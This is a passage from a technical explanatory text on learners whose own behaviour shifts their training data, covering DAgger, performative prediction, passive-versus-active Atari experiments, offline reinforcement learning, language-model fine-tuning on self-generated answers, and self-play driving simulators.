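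4. The program adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and fits the next policy to the whole collection.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for many rounds, and the engineers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also take control for a random share of the steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the collection with states that a better policy will never reach.

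Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A linear model steered from an image of 25 by 19 pixels, and each round added one lap of about 1,000 examples. When the model trained only on expert laps, more data did not improve it, because the laps were nearly identical and showed no recoveries. *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* reports that this model fell off three to four times per lap. With DAgger, the same kind of model stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

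Results were similar in the game Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player often got stuck right in front of one. DAgger's later rounds included labels for that position, and its players learned to get free.

Each round's data come from a different policy, so DAgger's guarantee uses *no-regret learning*, a theory that allows the data to change arbitrarily from round to round, instead of the i.i.d. assumption. Over many rounds, the average loss of a no-regret method approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. If that best policy has an error rate of ε on the data from all rounds, then after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, DAgger produces a policy whose extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant. This bound grows in proportion to T instead of T², as long as u does not grow with T. The proof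 assumes a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks do not meet this condition, although DAgger often works well with them.

Each round of training in DAgger is supervised learning, because it uses no rewards and every example has a correct answer. But the learner's own behaviour changes its training data. So this kind of change also happens outside reinforcement learning, and it can help a supervised learner whose predictions determine what it sees next.

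This method needs an expert who can give good answers in bad situations. Today's driving systems often use a program as the expert, since a program can label millions of states. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) train such a teacher by reinforcement learning in a simplified simulator, then use it to label the states that a camera-based student gets into. However, in *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) found that about 30% of the plans a widely used expert program recommended in the moments before a collision would still have led to a crash. They also report that most end-to-end driving systems, which go directly from sensor data to a driving plan, still learn mainly from fixed recordings.

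### When cloning survives a long drive

The T² argument was the standard case against behaviour cloning for more than a decade. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can need far fewer recordings than this argument implies. They asked how low the error rate becomes after training on n recorded drives, without disputing how much harm a given error rate can do.

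Their argument considers whole drives and defines ρ as the chance that the clone disagrees with the expert at least once during a drive. The clone and the expert produce the same drive up to the first disagreement, so ρ is the same whichever is driving, and an estimate from the expert's drives also applies to the clone's. If the total reward of a drive lies between 0 and R, the clone's average reward is at most R·ρ below the expert's. In the running example, ρ is at most 0.06 and R is 600, so the bound is again 36.

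Foster and colleagues improved the estimate of ρ. Let K be the logarithm of the number of policies that training can choose from, which measures how much there is to learn. The older analysis showed that the error rate per step is at most about K/n, then multiplied this by T because an error could come at any step. Foster and colleagues proved that ρ itself is at most about K/n if training minimises the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. With K = 10 and 1,000 recorded drives, and leaving out constant factors, the new bound on ρ is 1%. The old bound is 600%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%.

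If the total reward has a fixed range, such as one point for arriving, the clone's expected loss does not depend on the length of the drive. If every step can earn a point, the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². Foster and colleagues also construct a case in which no method can do better than this, even one that can question the expert during practice, as DAgger does.

These results require several conditions:

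- The expert's exact policy must be among those that training can choose. Theorists call this *realizability*.
- The policy must use the same parameters throughout the drive, as nearly all practical systems do. With separate parameters for each step, the T² growth can return, and DAgger can help.
- The expert must be deterministic. If the expert acts partly at random and every step can earn a point, the number of recordings needed can grow with T², with or without practice.

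Realizability is the hardest condition to meet in driving. If even the best available policy errs at a rate of 0.0001 in the expert's states, the bound for the simplest form of cloning returns to 36, no matter how many drives the engineers record. *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* calls the assumption generally far too strict. A human driver can hear a siren or remember a junction, but a network that receives only the current camera image cannot reproduce decisions that depend on sound or memory. The kart probably fails the condition too, since a linear function of 475 pixels is unlikely to match a person's joystick movements exactly.

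The theorem is also harder to apply to steering, because it counts every disagreement, however small. That suits a game with nine possible actions, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a clone of a deterministic driver will almost always be slightly off. ρ will then be close to 1 even if the car drives well.

Experiments by Foster and colleagues nevertheless suggest that length alone need not make a task hard to copy. The researchers trained networks to copy expert networks on tasks of 50 to 500 steps. The gap between the copy's performance and the expert's hardly depended on length for a simulated walking figure with continuous joint movements, and it shrank with length in the Atari game BeamRider. It grew slightly in a simple driving game and clearly in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, which Foster and colleagues attribute to the more complex policies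 that the longer versions required. Each copy had the same architecture as its expert, so the experiments met the realizability condition by design and are weak evidence about copying people.

Foster and colleagues themselves expect practice with an expert to help in many real tasks. In one of their examples, the expert's first move follows a very complicated rule, but a wrong first move is easy to correct. Cloning needs many recordings to learn the rule, while DAgger can learn the correction from a few episodes without learning the rule.

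Driving researchers still treat compounding errors as a practical obstacle. Rowe and colleagues write that collecting more data does not by itself remove the weaknesses of cloning, since recordings of people cover too few of the states a car can get into. This is compatible with the theorem, because more recordings can make a first error rare if the network can imitate the driver exactly, but may still not teach it what to do after one. The case for practice therefore depends less on the length of the drive than it once seemed to, and more on imperfect imitation.

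### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A supervised model can change its own data even if it never controls anything directly. The i.i.d. assumption rules this out in theory, but Krueger and colleagues point out that it often remains possible in practice, for example when a recommender keeps learning from its users. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives a mathematical account of such cases.

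Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results when people use that model. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

Risk(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

There are two ways to define a good model in this setting. A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data that it has itself produced:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ_stable)

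A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all:

θ_optimal = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ)

The first definition keeps the data fixed as θ varies, while the second lets the data change with θ. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes optimality as counterfactual, because testing whether a model is optimal means comparing it with other models on the data those models would have produced.

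For example, a service might announce each morning the probability θ of a traffic jam on a bridge. Without a warning, jams occur on 30% of days. A warning sends some drivers to another route, so the true probability falls to 0.3 − 0.5θ. The service scores its forecast by the squared error, which is (θ − 1)² on a day with a jam and θ² on a day without. If the data stay fixed, the best forecast is the observed frequency of jams.

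The stable forecast satisfies θ = 0.3 − 0.5θ, so it is 20%, and jams then occur on 20% of days. Its average squared error is 0.160. The optimal forecast is 27.5%. It overstates the frequency of jams, which then occur on only 16.25% of days, but its average squared error is lower, at about 0.149, because the higher forecast makes jams rarer and the traffic easier to predict.

### Why retraining and reinforcement learning aim at different targets

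Companies often deal with shifting data by retraining on the latest batch. In the performative setting, each round chooses

θ_next = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ_current)

If the bridge service starts with no warning, it observes jams on 30% of days and announces 30%. Jams then fall to 15%, so it announces 15%, and jams rise to 22.5%. Each round halves the distance between the forecast and 20%, the stable forecast. A model that retraining no longer changes is stable by definition, because it is already the best model for the data it produces.

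Retraining does not always converge. Suppose that jams occur on 60% of days without a warning, and that a 60% warning prevents all of them. With each retraining, the service would switch between announcing 60% and 0%, and this would continue forever. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) compares this kind of repeated retraining to a game of cat and mouse. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss is smooth and strongly convex.

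Even when retraining converges, it can miss the optimum, because it treats each batch of data as given and so ignores part of the effect of changing θ. Changing the forecast changes the error on the existing data, but it also changes the data. At 20%, the first effect is zero, but raising the forecast by one percentage point turns half a percent of all days from days with a jam into days without one. The error is 0.64 on a day with a jam and 0.04 on a day without one, so the second effect lowers the average error by 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 for each unit of increase in θ.

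In reinforcement learning, a policy can improve only by changing its data. *Performative Prediction* notes that reinforcement learning can be seen as a case of its own framework. Let θ be the policy's parameters, let D(θ) be the drives that the policy produces, and let the loss of a drive be the negative of its return. Changing θ can't alter the return of a drive that the simulator has already recorded. Every policy, from the worst to the best, is therefore trivially stable, so stability doesn't show how to improve a policy. The second definition measures the effect of producing different drives, which the action values in the policy gradient already include.

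Reinforcement learning aims only at something like the performative optimum, because gradient methods can stall before reaching it, as happened with the car that never left the car park.

The optimum may also move if the environment responds to the policy between releases. Suppose a company trains its cars in a simulator that copies today's traffic. Once the cars are on the road, other drivers notice that the cars always give way, so they start to cut in. The company then updates the simulator and trains again. In each round it looks for the best policy for current traffic, but repeating these rounds is a form of retraining and can settle on a policy that is merely stable. To find the performative optimum, the company would also have to predict how other drivers will adapt to a policy it has not yet released. Researchers study both stability and optimality in such cases under the name *performative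 reinforcement learning*, and *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent example.

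## Experiments that deny a learner its own data

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) compared two identical programs learning to play Atari video games, one from data it gathered itself and the other from the first program's data. The idea came from an experiment that the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They coupled two kittens so that one kitten's walking also moved the other. Both kittens saw the same things, but only the one that controlled the movement developed adequate vision.

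### Two learners, one player

The Atari learners used Double-DQN, a standard method in which a network takes the screen as input and estimates the action value of each joystick move. The program usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it makes a random one. It keeps the last million steps in a replay buffer and trains the network on random batches from it. Training uses the rule that filled in the three-state car's table, but updates a network instead. Part of the target for each estimate is itself one of the learner's estimates. This is called *bootstrapping*, and it can spread an error in one estimate to others.

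In the *tandem* experiment, an active agent plays for 200 rounds of a million steps each. A passive agent with the same architecture trains on the same batches in the same order. The two networks differ only in their random starting weights. The passive agent plays only in the tests after each round, and those games never enter its training data.

Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for its twin. In supervised learning, by contrast, two image classifiers that train on the same photographs from different starting weights usually end up about equally accurate. Ostrovski and colleagues saw the passive agent's failure again in simple control tasks, in a set of miniature Atari games and with a more elaborate agent. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) used the same set-up and found that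 the passive network's internal features also had a lower rank, meaning fewer of them were independent.

The passive agent's data shifted throughout training from a beginner's games to a good player's, exactly as the active agent's did, but the passive agent had no influence on that shift. The experiment therefore separates a change in the data from a change that the learner causes, and only the agent that caused the change learned well.

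### Why the passive agent's errors persist

The two networks gave similar values to the moves the active agent usually made, but their values for other moves differed more. After 100 million steps, the highest-valued move differed between the networks in more than 75% of states, averaged over the 57 games. In about 12 games, the passive network also greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training continued.

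Ostrovski and colleagues think the main cause is wrong extrapolation to moves that rarely appear in the data. If an agent has ten possible moves and makes a random one 1% of the time, each move it doesn't prefer turns up only about once in a thousand visits to a state. A table could still learn the value of that move, given enough visits, but in a network, adjustments for the common moves can outweigh those from such rare examples.

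An example with two cars shows why this hurts only the passive agent. Suppose the active car's network overrates swerving left, and the passive car's network overrates swerving right. The active car swerves left and crashes. Both networks train on the crash, so both learn not to swerve left. But the active car's network doesn't overrate swerving right, so the car rarely does it, and the data contain almost nothing to correct the passive network. In its next test, the passive car swerves right and crashes, but its network never trains on that crash.

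Several tests support this diagnosis:

- When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes ignored the chosen move and repeated the previous one, made no substantial difference.
- Extra training on the same batches made the passive agent worse, so its problem was not too little training.
- When the passive network copied the active network's estimates for every move, including the rare ones, the gap shrank greatly and closed entirely in some games.
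- When the passive network borrowed the first four of the active network's five layers and trained only the last, it played about as well as the active agent.

The researchers also varied the width and depth of the networks, but the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other about the effect.

Earlier researchers had often blamed bootstrapping. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network towards the same targets as the active one, computed from the active network's estimates. The passive network no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it.

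### A good player that gets worse

The *forked tandem* experiment starts with one trained agent. The researchers copy it and freeze the original, which keeps playing while the copy trains on the original's games. The two start with the same weights, so at first the copy's data are exactly what it would have produced itself.

The copy's play nevertheless deteriorated quickly in all but the easiest games. Limitless data did not prevent this, because the frozen player rarely varied its moves. The copy's play declined more slowly when it trained instead on a frozen buffer of a million steps from many successive versions of the player.

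Another version of the experiment removed bootstrapping. The copy used ordinary supervised learning to predict the total reward that had actually followed each recorded move. Its predictions became accurate on the recorded data, but its play collapsed when it used them to choose moves. A new network trained on the same task from random weights never played better than chance. Theory guarantees that a learner can take one cautious step using data from its starting policy, but this agent switched at once to whichever move had the highest estimate, and some of those estimates were wrong.

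So a learner that has generated its own data still has to generate more as its policy changes. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data, unless something else restrains it. Their evidence comes mainly from one family of methods, which learn the values of actions and choose the action with the highest value, and they ran most of the detailed tests on only four games.

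### A small share of practice goes a long way

The passive agent doesn't need to generate all its data. In a further experiment, both agents played and filled their own buffers, and the passive agent trained on data from both buffers. The gap between the agents shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data were its own, and disappeared when half were.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a very different learner, DreamerV3, in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains its policy on imagined episodes inside that model. On 31 simulated tasks, most of them in robotics, learners that trained on another agent's data generally did worse, even though the rules of the environment, which a world model has to learn, don't depend on who is acting. The policy learned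 to exploit errors in the model's predictions and then, in the real environment, went to places that the data barely covered. In a simple maze, the active agent's final route ran through cells that it had typically visited 650 times in training. The routes of the two offline agents ran through cells with typical counts of 54.5 and 37, and neither agent reached the goal.

Practice again recovered most of the lost performance. An offline learner that gathered about 10% of its data itself performed as well as the active agent on the tasks that Chen, Shi and colleagues highlight. They then let it practise only when its world model predicted its own test episodes much less accurately than the stored ones. This gave similar results with 5.67% self-generated data on average, ranging from 0.5% in a version of Space Invaders to 9.8% in a task where a robot arm picks up and moves an object. The learner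 also needed regular test episodes to decide when to practise, so the method required more interaction with the environment than these percentages suggest.

The offline learners also performed much better when the active agent had explored places where its model was uncertain. On two hard tasks, however, pure exploration produced too much irrelevant data, and mixing exploration with ordinary practice worked better on at least one of them. The offline learner did worse with data from only the later, more skilled half of training than with the full record, because the later data covered too few situations.

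### Learning from a complete record

The strongest evidence that a learner can do without its own data predates the tandem experiment. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) recorded the entire training of DQN agents on 60 Atari games. Each agent saw 200 million frames and chose a move on every fourth one, which gave 50 million recorded steps. The researchers then trained new agents on these records, without letting them collect any data of their own.

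In the table, random play scores 0% and the fully trained original agent scores 100%. Adam is a newer rule for adjusting a network's weights. QR-DQN predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average, and REM trains many estimates in random combinations.

| Offline learner | Median score | Games in which it beat the original, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN with Adam | 111.9% | 41 |
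| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

Most of these learners did better than the best policy in their data, although the data never changed. On five games, QR-DQN and REM roughly matched the original agent when trained on a random tenth of the record, but did drastically worse with a hundredth. When trained only on the first 20 million frames, which recorded poor play, they still beat the best policy in those frames in most games.

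Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that the difference from their own results comes from the amount of data. Their passive agent drew its batches from a buffer that held only a million steps at a time. A larger buffer helped, but mostly delayed the decline instead of preventing it. Switching to Adam improved both agents and left the gap between them about the same.

The Atari study's success is less complete than it looks in the table, for two reasons. First, the new agents trained on games that an earlier agent had played at every level of skill as it learned, so a changing policy still shaped the data, even though it wasn't the new learner's. Second, the new agents got worse if they trained for too long, and Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi used test games to decide when to stop. Engineers couldn't run a similar test on a car that can never drive during training. The results show that a good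 policy can appear while a network trains on fixed data, but not that it would last if training continued.

### What later offline methods added

Later methods are designed to prevent the errors that practice would have corrected. Some, called pessimistic, lower the estimated value of actions that are rare or absent in the data. A pessimistic version of the passive car would give swerving right a low value, because it has hardly any record of the result. Other methods penalise the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour, or consider only actions that occur in the data. A learner trained in any of these ways may reject a good action merely because nobody tried it.

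In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) asked whether more data would let such methods solve hard problems. They used four simulated tasks, including moving eight cubes with a robot arm and steering a humanoid through a giant maze, with up to a billion recorded steps per task. They made the tests unusually favourable by using exact measurements instead of camera images and data that covered the relevant situations. None of the four standard methods they tested, including a form of behaviour cloning, solved all four tasks. All four methods failed completely on the eight-cube task, and on many tasks performance stopped improving well before it was good. Using a network with 591 million parameters did not solve the problem either.

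Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks. Many offline methods bootstrap, and small errors in the targets add up over a long chain of steps. In a test with a simulated combination lock, which returns to the start after any wrong choice, a learner that looked 64 steps ahead did better on long combinations than one that looked one step ahead. Shortening the chain also greatly improved results on the robot tasks. Bootstrapping looks more harmful here than in the tandem experiments, but the two findings are compatible, because the Atari agents failed for lack of data on certain actions, a problem Park and colleagues had deliberately removed. They did not compare their learners with ones that practised, so their results show a limit of current offline methods but not how much practice would have helped.

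The gap therefore remained in 2025, although modest amounts of practice could close much of it. Researchers now often train a policy on a fixed record and then let it practise. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *ANCHOR* (2026), for example, both study this combination.

### Language models that learn from their own answers

Reinforcement learning for language models allows a cleaner comparison, because the prompts can stay the same while only the answers change. A model chooses each word based on the prompt and the words it has already written, so its policy affects most of what it sees after the prompt. Developers can train it on its own answers, which change as it learns, or on a fixed collection of answers.

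Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often an eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote new training answers. Most versions used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which compares two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. One version used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which has the model write several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The researchers trained separate models for mathematics and for general requests. The table shows accuracy on a mathematics test and how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's replies to a reference model's.

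| When the model wrote new answers | Mathematics | Preferred replies |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Only before training | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | not tested |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | not tested | 78.7% |
| Every step (DPO and GRPO) | 58.1% to 58.7% | 75.2% to 83.1% |

The model improved even when it trained only on answers from its starting version, unlike the forked Atari player, which got worse. This is possibly because DPO measures every change against a reference model, which discourages large departures from it. But fresh answers helped considerably more, and in mathematics, answers that were 100 steps old worked about as well as new ones.

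Fresh data also affect how well a model keeps its older abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. For each task, one group of models learned by GRPO from their own answers, and another by supervised training on fixed answers to the same prompts. In mathematics and science, stronger models had written the fixed answers. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare models that were equally good at the new task. The models that learned from their own answers kept nearly all their performance on six unrelated tests, while supervised models with similar scores on the new task lost a substantial part of their older abilities.

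GRPO differs from supervised training in that the model writes the answers and also learns from wrong ones. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two more methods on the science questions. One trained the model only on its own correct answers and preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did. The other used fixed answers, both right and wrong, and behaved like ordinary supervised training. The benefit therefore came from training on the model's own answers, not from learning from wrong ones.

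Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in other models, using fixed answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for supervised training. When an eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned to follow detailed instructions, supervised training raised its accuracy on the new task by 25.2 percentage points and lowered its average on other tasks by 27.8. GRPO raised accuracy by 18.4 points and lowered the average on other tasks by 3.4. On arithmetic puzzles, GRPO produced a gain of 60.4 points with no loss on other tasks, while supervised training produced a gain of 25.5 and a loss of 36.4. Fixed data can therefore teach a language model a new task, sometimes better than its own answers can, but the model may lose much more of what it could already do.

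The two groups disagree about how to predict forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it depends on how far the model's answers on the new task have moved from those of the starting model, measured by KL divergence. A curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image task and 71% in their language models. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between this distance and forgetting, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. In some of their comparisons, the model that had moved further forgot less.

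In the image task, a network was given a handwritten digit and had to output any digit that matched it in being even or odd. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fixed labels that would solve the task with the smallest possible KL divergence from the starting network. Supervised training on these labels preserved old abilities even better than reinforcement learning did. Suitable data can therefore come from sources other than practice, but these labels still depended on the learner, because they were based on the starting network's own output probabilities with the wrong answers removed.

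A language model can produce something similar by writing several answers before training and keeping only the correct ones. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that training on these answers did not prevent forgetting. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general-knowledge questions lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 points under GRPO. A few sampled answers are only a tiny part of what a model might write, so training may have pulled it towards those particular texts. Writing new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts was enough to keep forgetting mild or absent in two Qwen models, which were at least as accurate as models trained on the larger model's answers.

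## Driving systems: how the data change as a car practises

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) let a real car learn to follow a lane by trial and error, starting from a network with random weights. They present this as the first time deep reinforcement learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, drove a real car. They used a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, on a 250-metre stretch of private road.

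### Eleven episodes on a private road

The network received the image from a single camera on the roof, along with the car's speed and steering angle, and output a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over, so a policy's total reward increased with the distance it drove on its own.

In each episode, the car followed its current policy with random noise added, so that it tried slightly different actions. When it left the lane and could not recover, the safety driver took control and put it back in the middle of the lane. Meanwhile, the program took about 25 seconds to make 250 updates to the network from its replay buffer. The next episode began with the updated policy. If an episode ended for a reason other than bad driving, such as another driver wanting to use the road, the engineers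 could discard that episode and restore the earlier network.

One version of the learner worked from raw pixels. Another first compressed each image into a few numbers, using a network trained to reconstruct the image from them. The table shows the best result for each policy.

| Policy | Training episodes | Distance driven in training | Training time | Interventions in the 250 m test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
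| Random actions | none | none | none | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | none | 11 |
| Learned from raw pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 minutes | 0 |

The training distances show how much the data changed. The raw-pixel learner drove an average of 8.5 metres per training episode, only slightly further than the 7.35 metres that random actions covered between interventions. In the test, the same learner averaged 143 metres. It therefore learned mostly from short drives that ended in an intervention, and long, uneventful drives became common only once it could drive. The learner with compressed images drove further in one clean run along the road than in all its training drives combined.

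A car that needs 34 interventions presumably points its camera at the roadside much more often than one that needs none, but Kendall and colleagues measured distance and interventions, not the content of the images. The safety driver kept the worst scenes out of the data by stepping in before the car reached a ditch.

A simpler kind of reinforcement learning had already worked on a real car in 2007. In *Learning to Drive a Real Car in 20 Minutes*, Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp trained a car to follow a GPS route in an area without obstacles. The car's reward depended on its distance from the route, whereas the Twizy had to find its lane in the camera image.

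### When the other cars learn too

In a simulator with traffic, engineers have to decide how the other cars behave. They can replay recordings of human drivers or write rules for the cars to follow. In *self-play*, copies of the learner drive the other cars.

Self-play changes the data in a second way, because the same action in the same situation can come to have a different result. When a car practises alone, its actions change but that result does not. In self-play, if a car pulls out at a junction early in training, the car on the main road may hit it, but later in training the other car may brake. For any single car, this is partly a concept shift, because the best action in the same scene depends on what the other drivers have learned. The shift is still auto-induced, since the other drivers use the learner's policy.

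*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play as an automatic curriculum. The traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, so the interactions get harder without anyone designing them. In chess, a better opponent is harder to beat, but in driving, better traffic can also make things easier, because good drivers avoid collisions that the learner would otherwise have caused.

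### Crash rates during training

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) plots this kind of change throughout a training run. The simulator used thousands of nine-second traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. It placed up to 64 cars at their recorded starting points and gave each its recorded end point as a goal. The cars shared one small network, which received positions and speeds instead of images and learned by PPO.

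Their curves cover 2 billion steps, or 24 hours on one graphics processor, and show the share of cars that reached their goals, collided or touched the edge of the road. At the start, the cars acted randomly and often hit each other and the road edges. Under the trained policy, about 0.5% of the cars that had to drive more than two metres collided, and about 0.6% left the road. These rates were still improving slowly in the last four hours. The roads and starting points came from the same set of recordings throughout, so the fall in crashes came from better driving.

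The length of the drives can change too. The simulator can be set to remove a car as soon as it crashes. Early in training, most cars then disappear within ten steps, the first second of a nine-second scene. The learner gets little data from the other eight seconds until it drives better. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that this setting may make some states hard to reach at all.

In the main experiments, cars received a penalty for crashing but kept driving. This gives the learner more varied data but creates a different risk. A car that acts randomly is much more likely to hit something than to reach its goal, so it may learn to stand still. Its collision rate would then fall even though it had not learned to drive, so crashes over training should be plotted alongside completed trips.

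A car also learns little from practice about situations that its starting points and goals rarely produce. Fewer than 2% of the recorded goals required reversing or a U-turn. When the researchers placed the goals behind the cars in 13 test scenes, only 53.5% of the cars reached them. After 15 minutes of further training on those scenes, all the cars did. The policy could therefore quickly learn to reach goals behind the car once its data included them, but this result does not show that it would do so in new scenes.

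### A trillion steps in GIGAFLOW

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play on a much larger scale. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. One policy controls all of these road users. It trained for a trillion steps in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Those steps amount to 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years, of driving.

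The researchers report that ordinary traffic, such as cars driving in an orderly line between junctions, makes up a growing share of the data as training progresses. This is the same change as in the example of the car and the ditches, and it leaves the learner with fewer informative examples.

Their figures can also be used to calculate how the average speed in the data changed. They give the total distance driven after 10 billion, 100 billion and a trillion steps, and each step represents 0.3 seconds of driving by one road user. Dividing the distance covered in each stage by the driving time gives the average speed for that stage.

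| Stage of training | Distance driven in this stage | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 billion steps | 3 million km | about 4 km/h |
| 10 billion to 100 billion steps | 87 million km | about 12 km/h |
| 100 billion to 1 trillion steps | 1,510 million km | about 20 km/h |

The distances are rounded and the averages include cars waiting in traffic, but a fivefold rise in average speed is too large for rounding to explain. Speed is one of the network's inputs, so the policy's observations changed as its driving improved. GIGAFLOW uses no camera images, so it provides no direct evidence about how images change.

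In a test where several motorway lanes narrowed to one, cars trained for 100 million steps drove out of their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps, they drove forward and avoided collisions, but only the cars on the right got through. After 10 billion, cars from the left lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion, every car got through without an incident.

The designers kept the traffic varied, so it never became entirely well behaved. They gave each road user different reward weights, so that some drove cautiously and others were likely to run red lights. They also had up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. The program did not train on these impaired drivers' experience, but the other cars still had to deal with them.

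The finished policy beat the best previous systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. In simulated traffic made up of its own copies, set to drive safely, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a figure of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. This comparison favours the policy, because simulated copies don't behave like real traffic.

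On one benchmark, the policy drove among rule-based cars in 44,097 scenes of eight seconds each, about 98 hours in total, and had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all of them and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault, or about one every 20 hours. The scenes contained sensor errors and some erratic cars, so this rate isn't quite comparable with the record of 17.5 years. But the gap is so large that the 17.5-year record should count as a result about traffic among copies of the policy, not about traffic in general.

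### From positions to pictures

GIGAFLOW gives its policy the positions of nearby cars, but a real car has to work them out from its sensors. Rowe and colleagues therefore built Gigapixel, a simulator that draws a simple picture from each car's viewpoint, with boxes for vehicles, strips for lanes and small spheres for traffic lights.

Training a large image network by reinforcement learning alone would take too long. Even with a small network, it needed about 3,000 times as many steps to reach a given driving score as *self-play DAgger*, a method that combines self-play with expert labels for the learner's own mistakes. Self-play DAgger works as follows:

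1. A small teacher network, which receives exact positions, learns by reinforcement learning in self-play for 25 billion steps.
2. A student network, which receives pictures, drives all the vehicles in each scene for 150 million steps.
3. In the states that the student reaches, the program starts a copy of the simulation and lets the teacher drive on from there for a short time. The student learns to predict the teacher's path.

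Finally, the researchers adapt the student to real cameras. They retrain only the part that processes images, using real photographs paired with matching simulated pictures.

Human recordings supply the maps and starting positions, but the student never learns to copy a human driver's path. Rowe and colleagues compared the student with the same network trained on human driving logs. They tested two versions of the network, one that chooses among 64 paths it proposes and one that produces a single path. HUGSIM is a simulator built from real scenes, in which the policy's actions determine what happens next. NAVSIM-v2 scores planned paths, first from normal positions and then from displaced ones. Higher scores are better.

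| Test | 64 paths, human logs | 64 paths, self-play | One path, human logs | One path, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUGSIM, overall | 35.7 | 38.5 | 20.7 | 33.2 |
| HUGSIM, hardest scenes | 32.5 | 21.6 | 25.8 | 24.6 |
| NAVSIM-v2, overall | 48.3 | 50.1 | 25.5 | 29.5 |
| NAVSIM-v2, normal positions | 80.9 | 77.8 | 65.2 | 60.9 |
| NAVSIM-v2, displaced positions | 59.4 | 63.5 | 38.4 | 45.5 |

Self-play made the networks better at driving from displaced positions and slightly worse from normal ones, which fits the theory of compounding errors. But networks can also get examples of recovery without practising. When the 64-path network trained on human logs plus simulated recovery data, it scored 38.1 on HUGSIM, almost as high as the self-play network, and 54.7 on NAVSIM-v2, higher than the self-play network. Rowe and colleagues point out that the recovery data was built from paths selected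 because they score well on NAVSIM-v2. Even so, the result resembles ALVINN's success with shifted images.

In HUGSIM's hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, the 64-path network trained on human logs did much better than the self-play network. After watching examples, Rowe and colleagues concluded that the network trained on logs escaped by driving fast, while the self-play network gave way and got stuck. Across the whole benchmark, the network trained on logs averaged 5.27 metres per second when it collided, compared with 1.95 for the self-play network.

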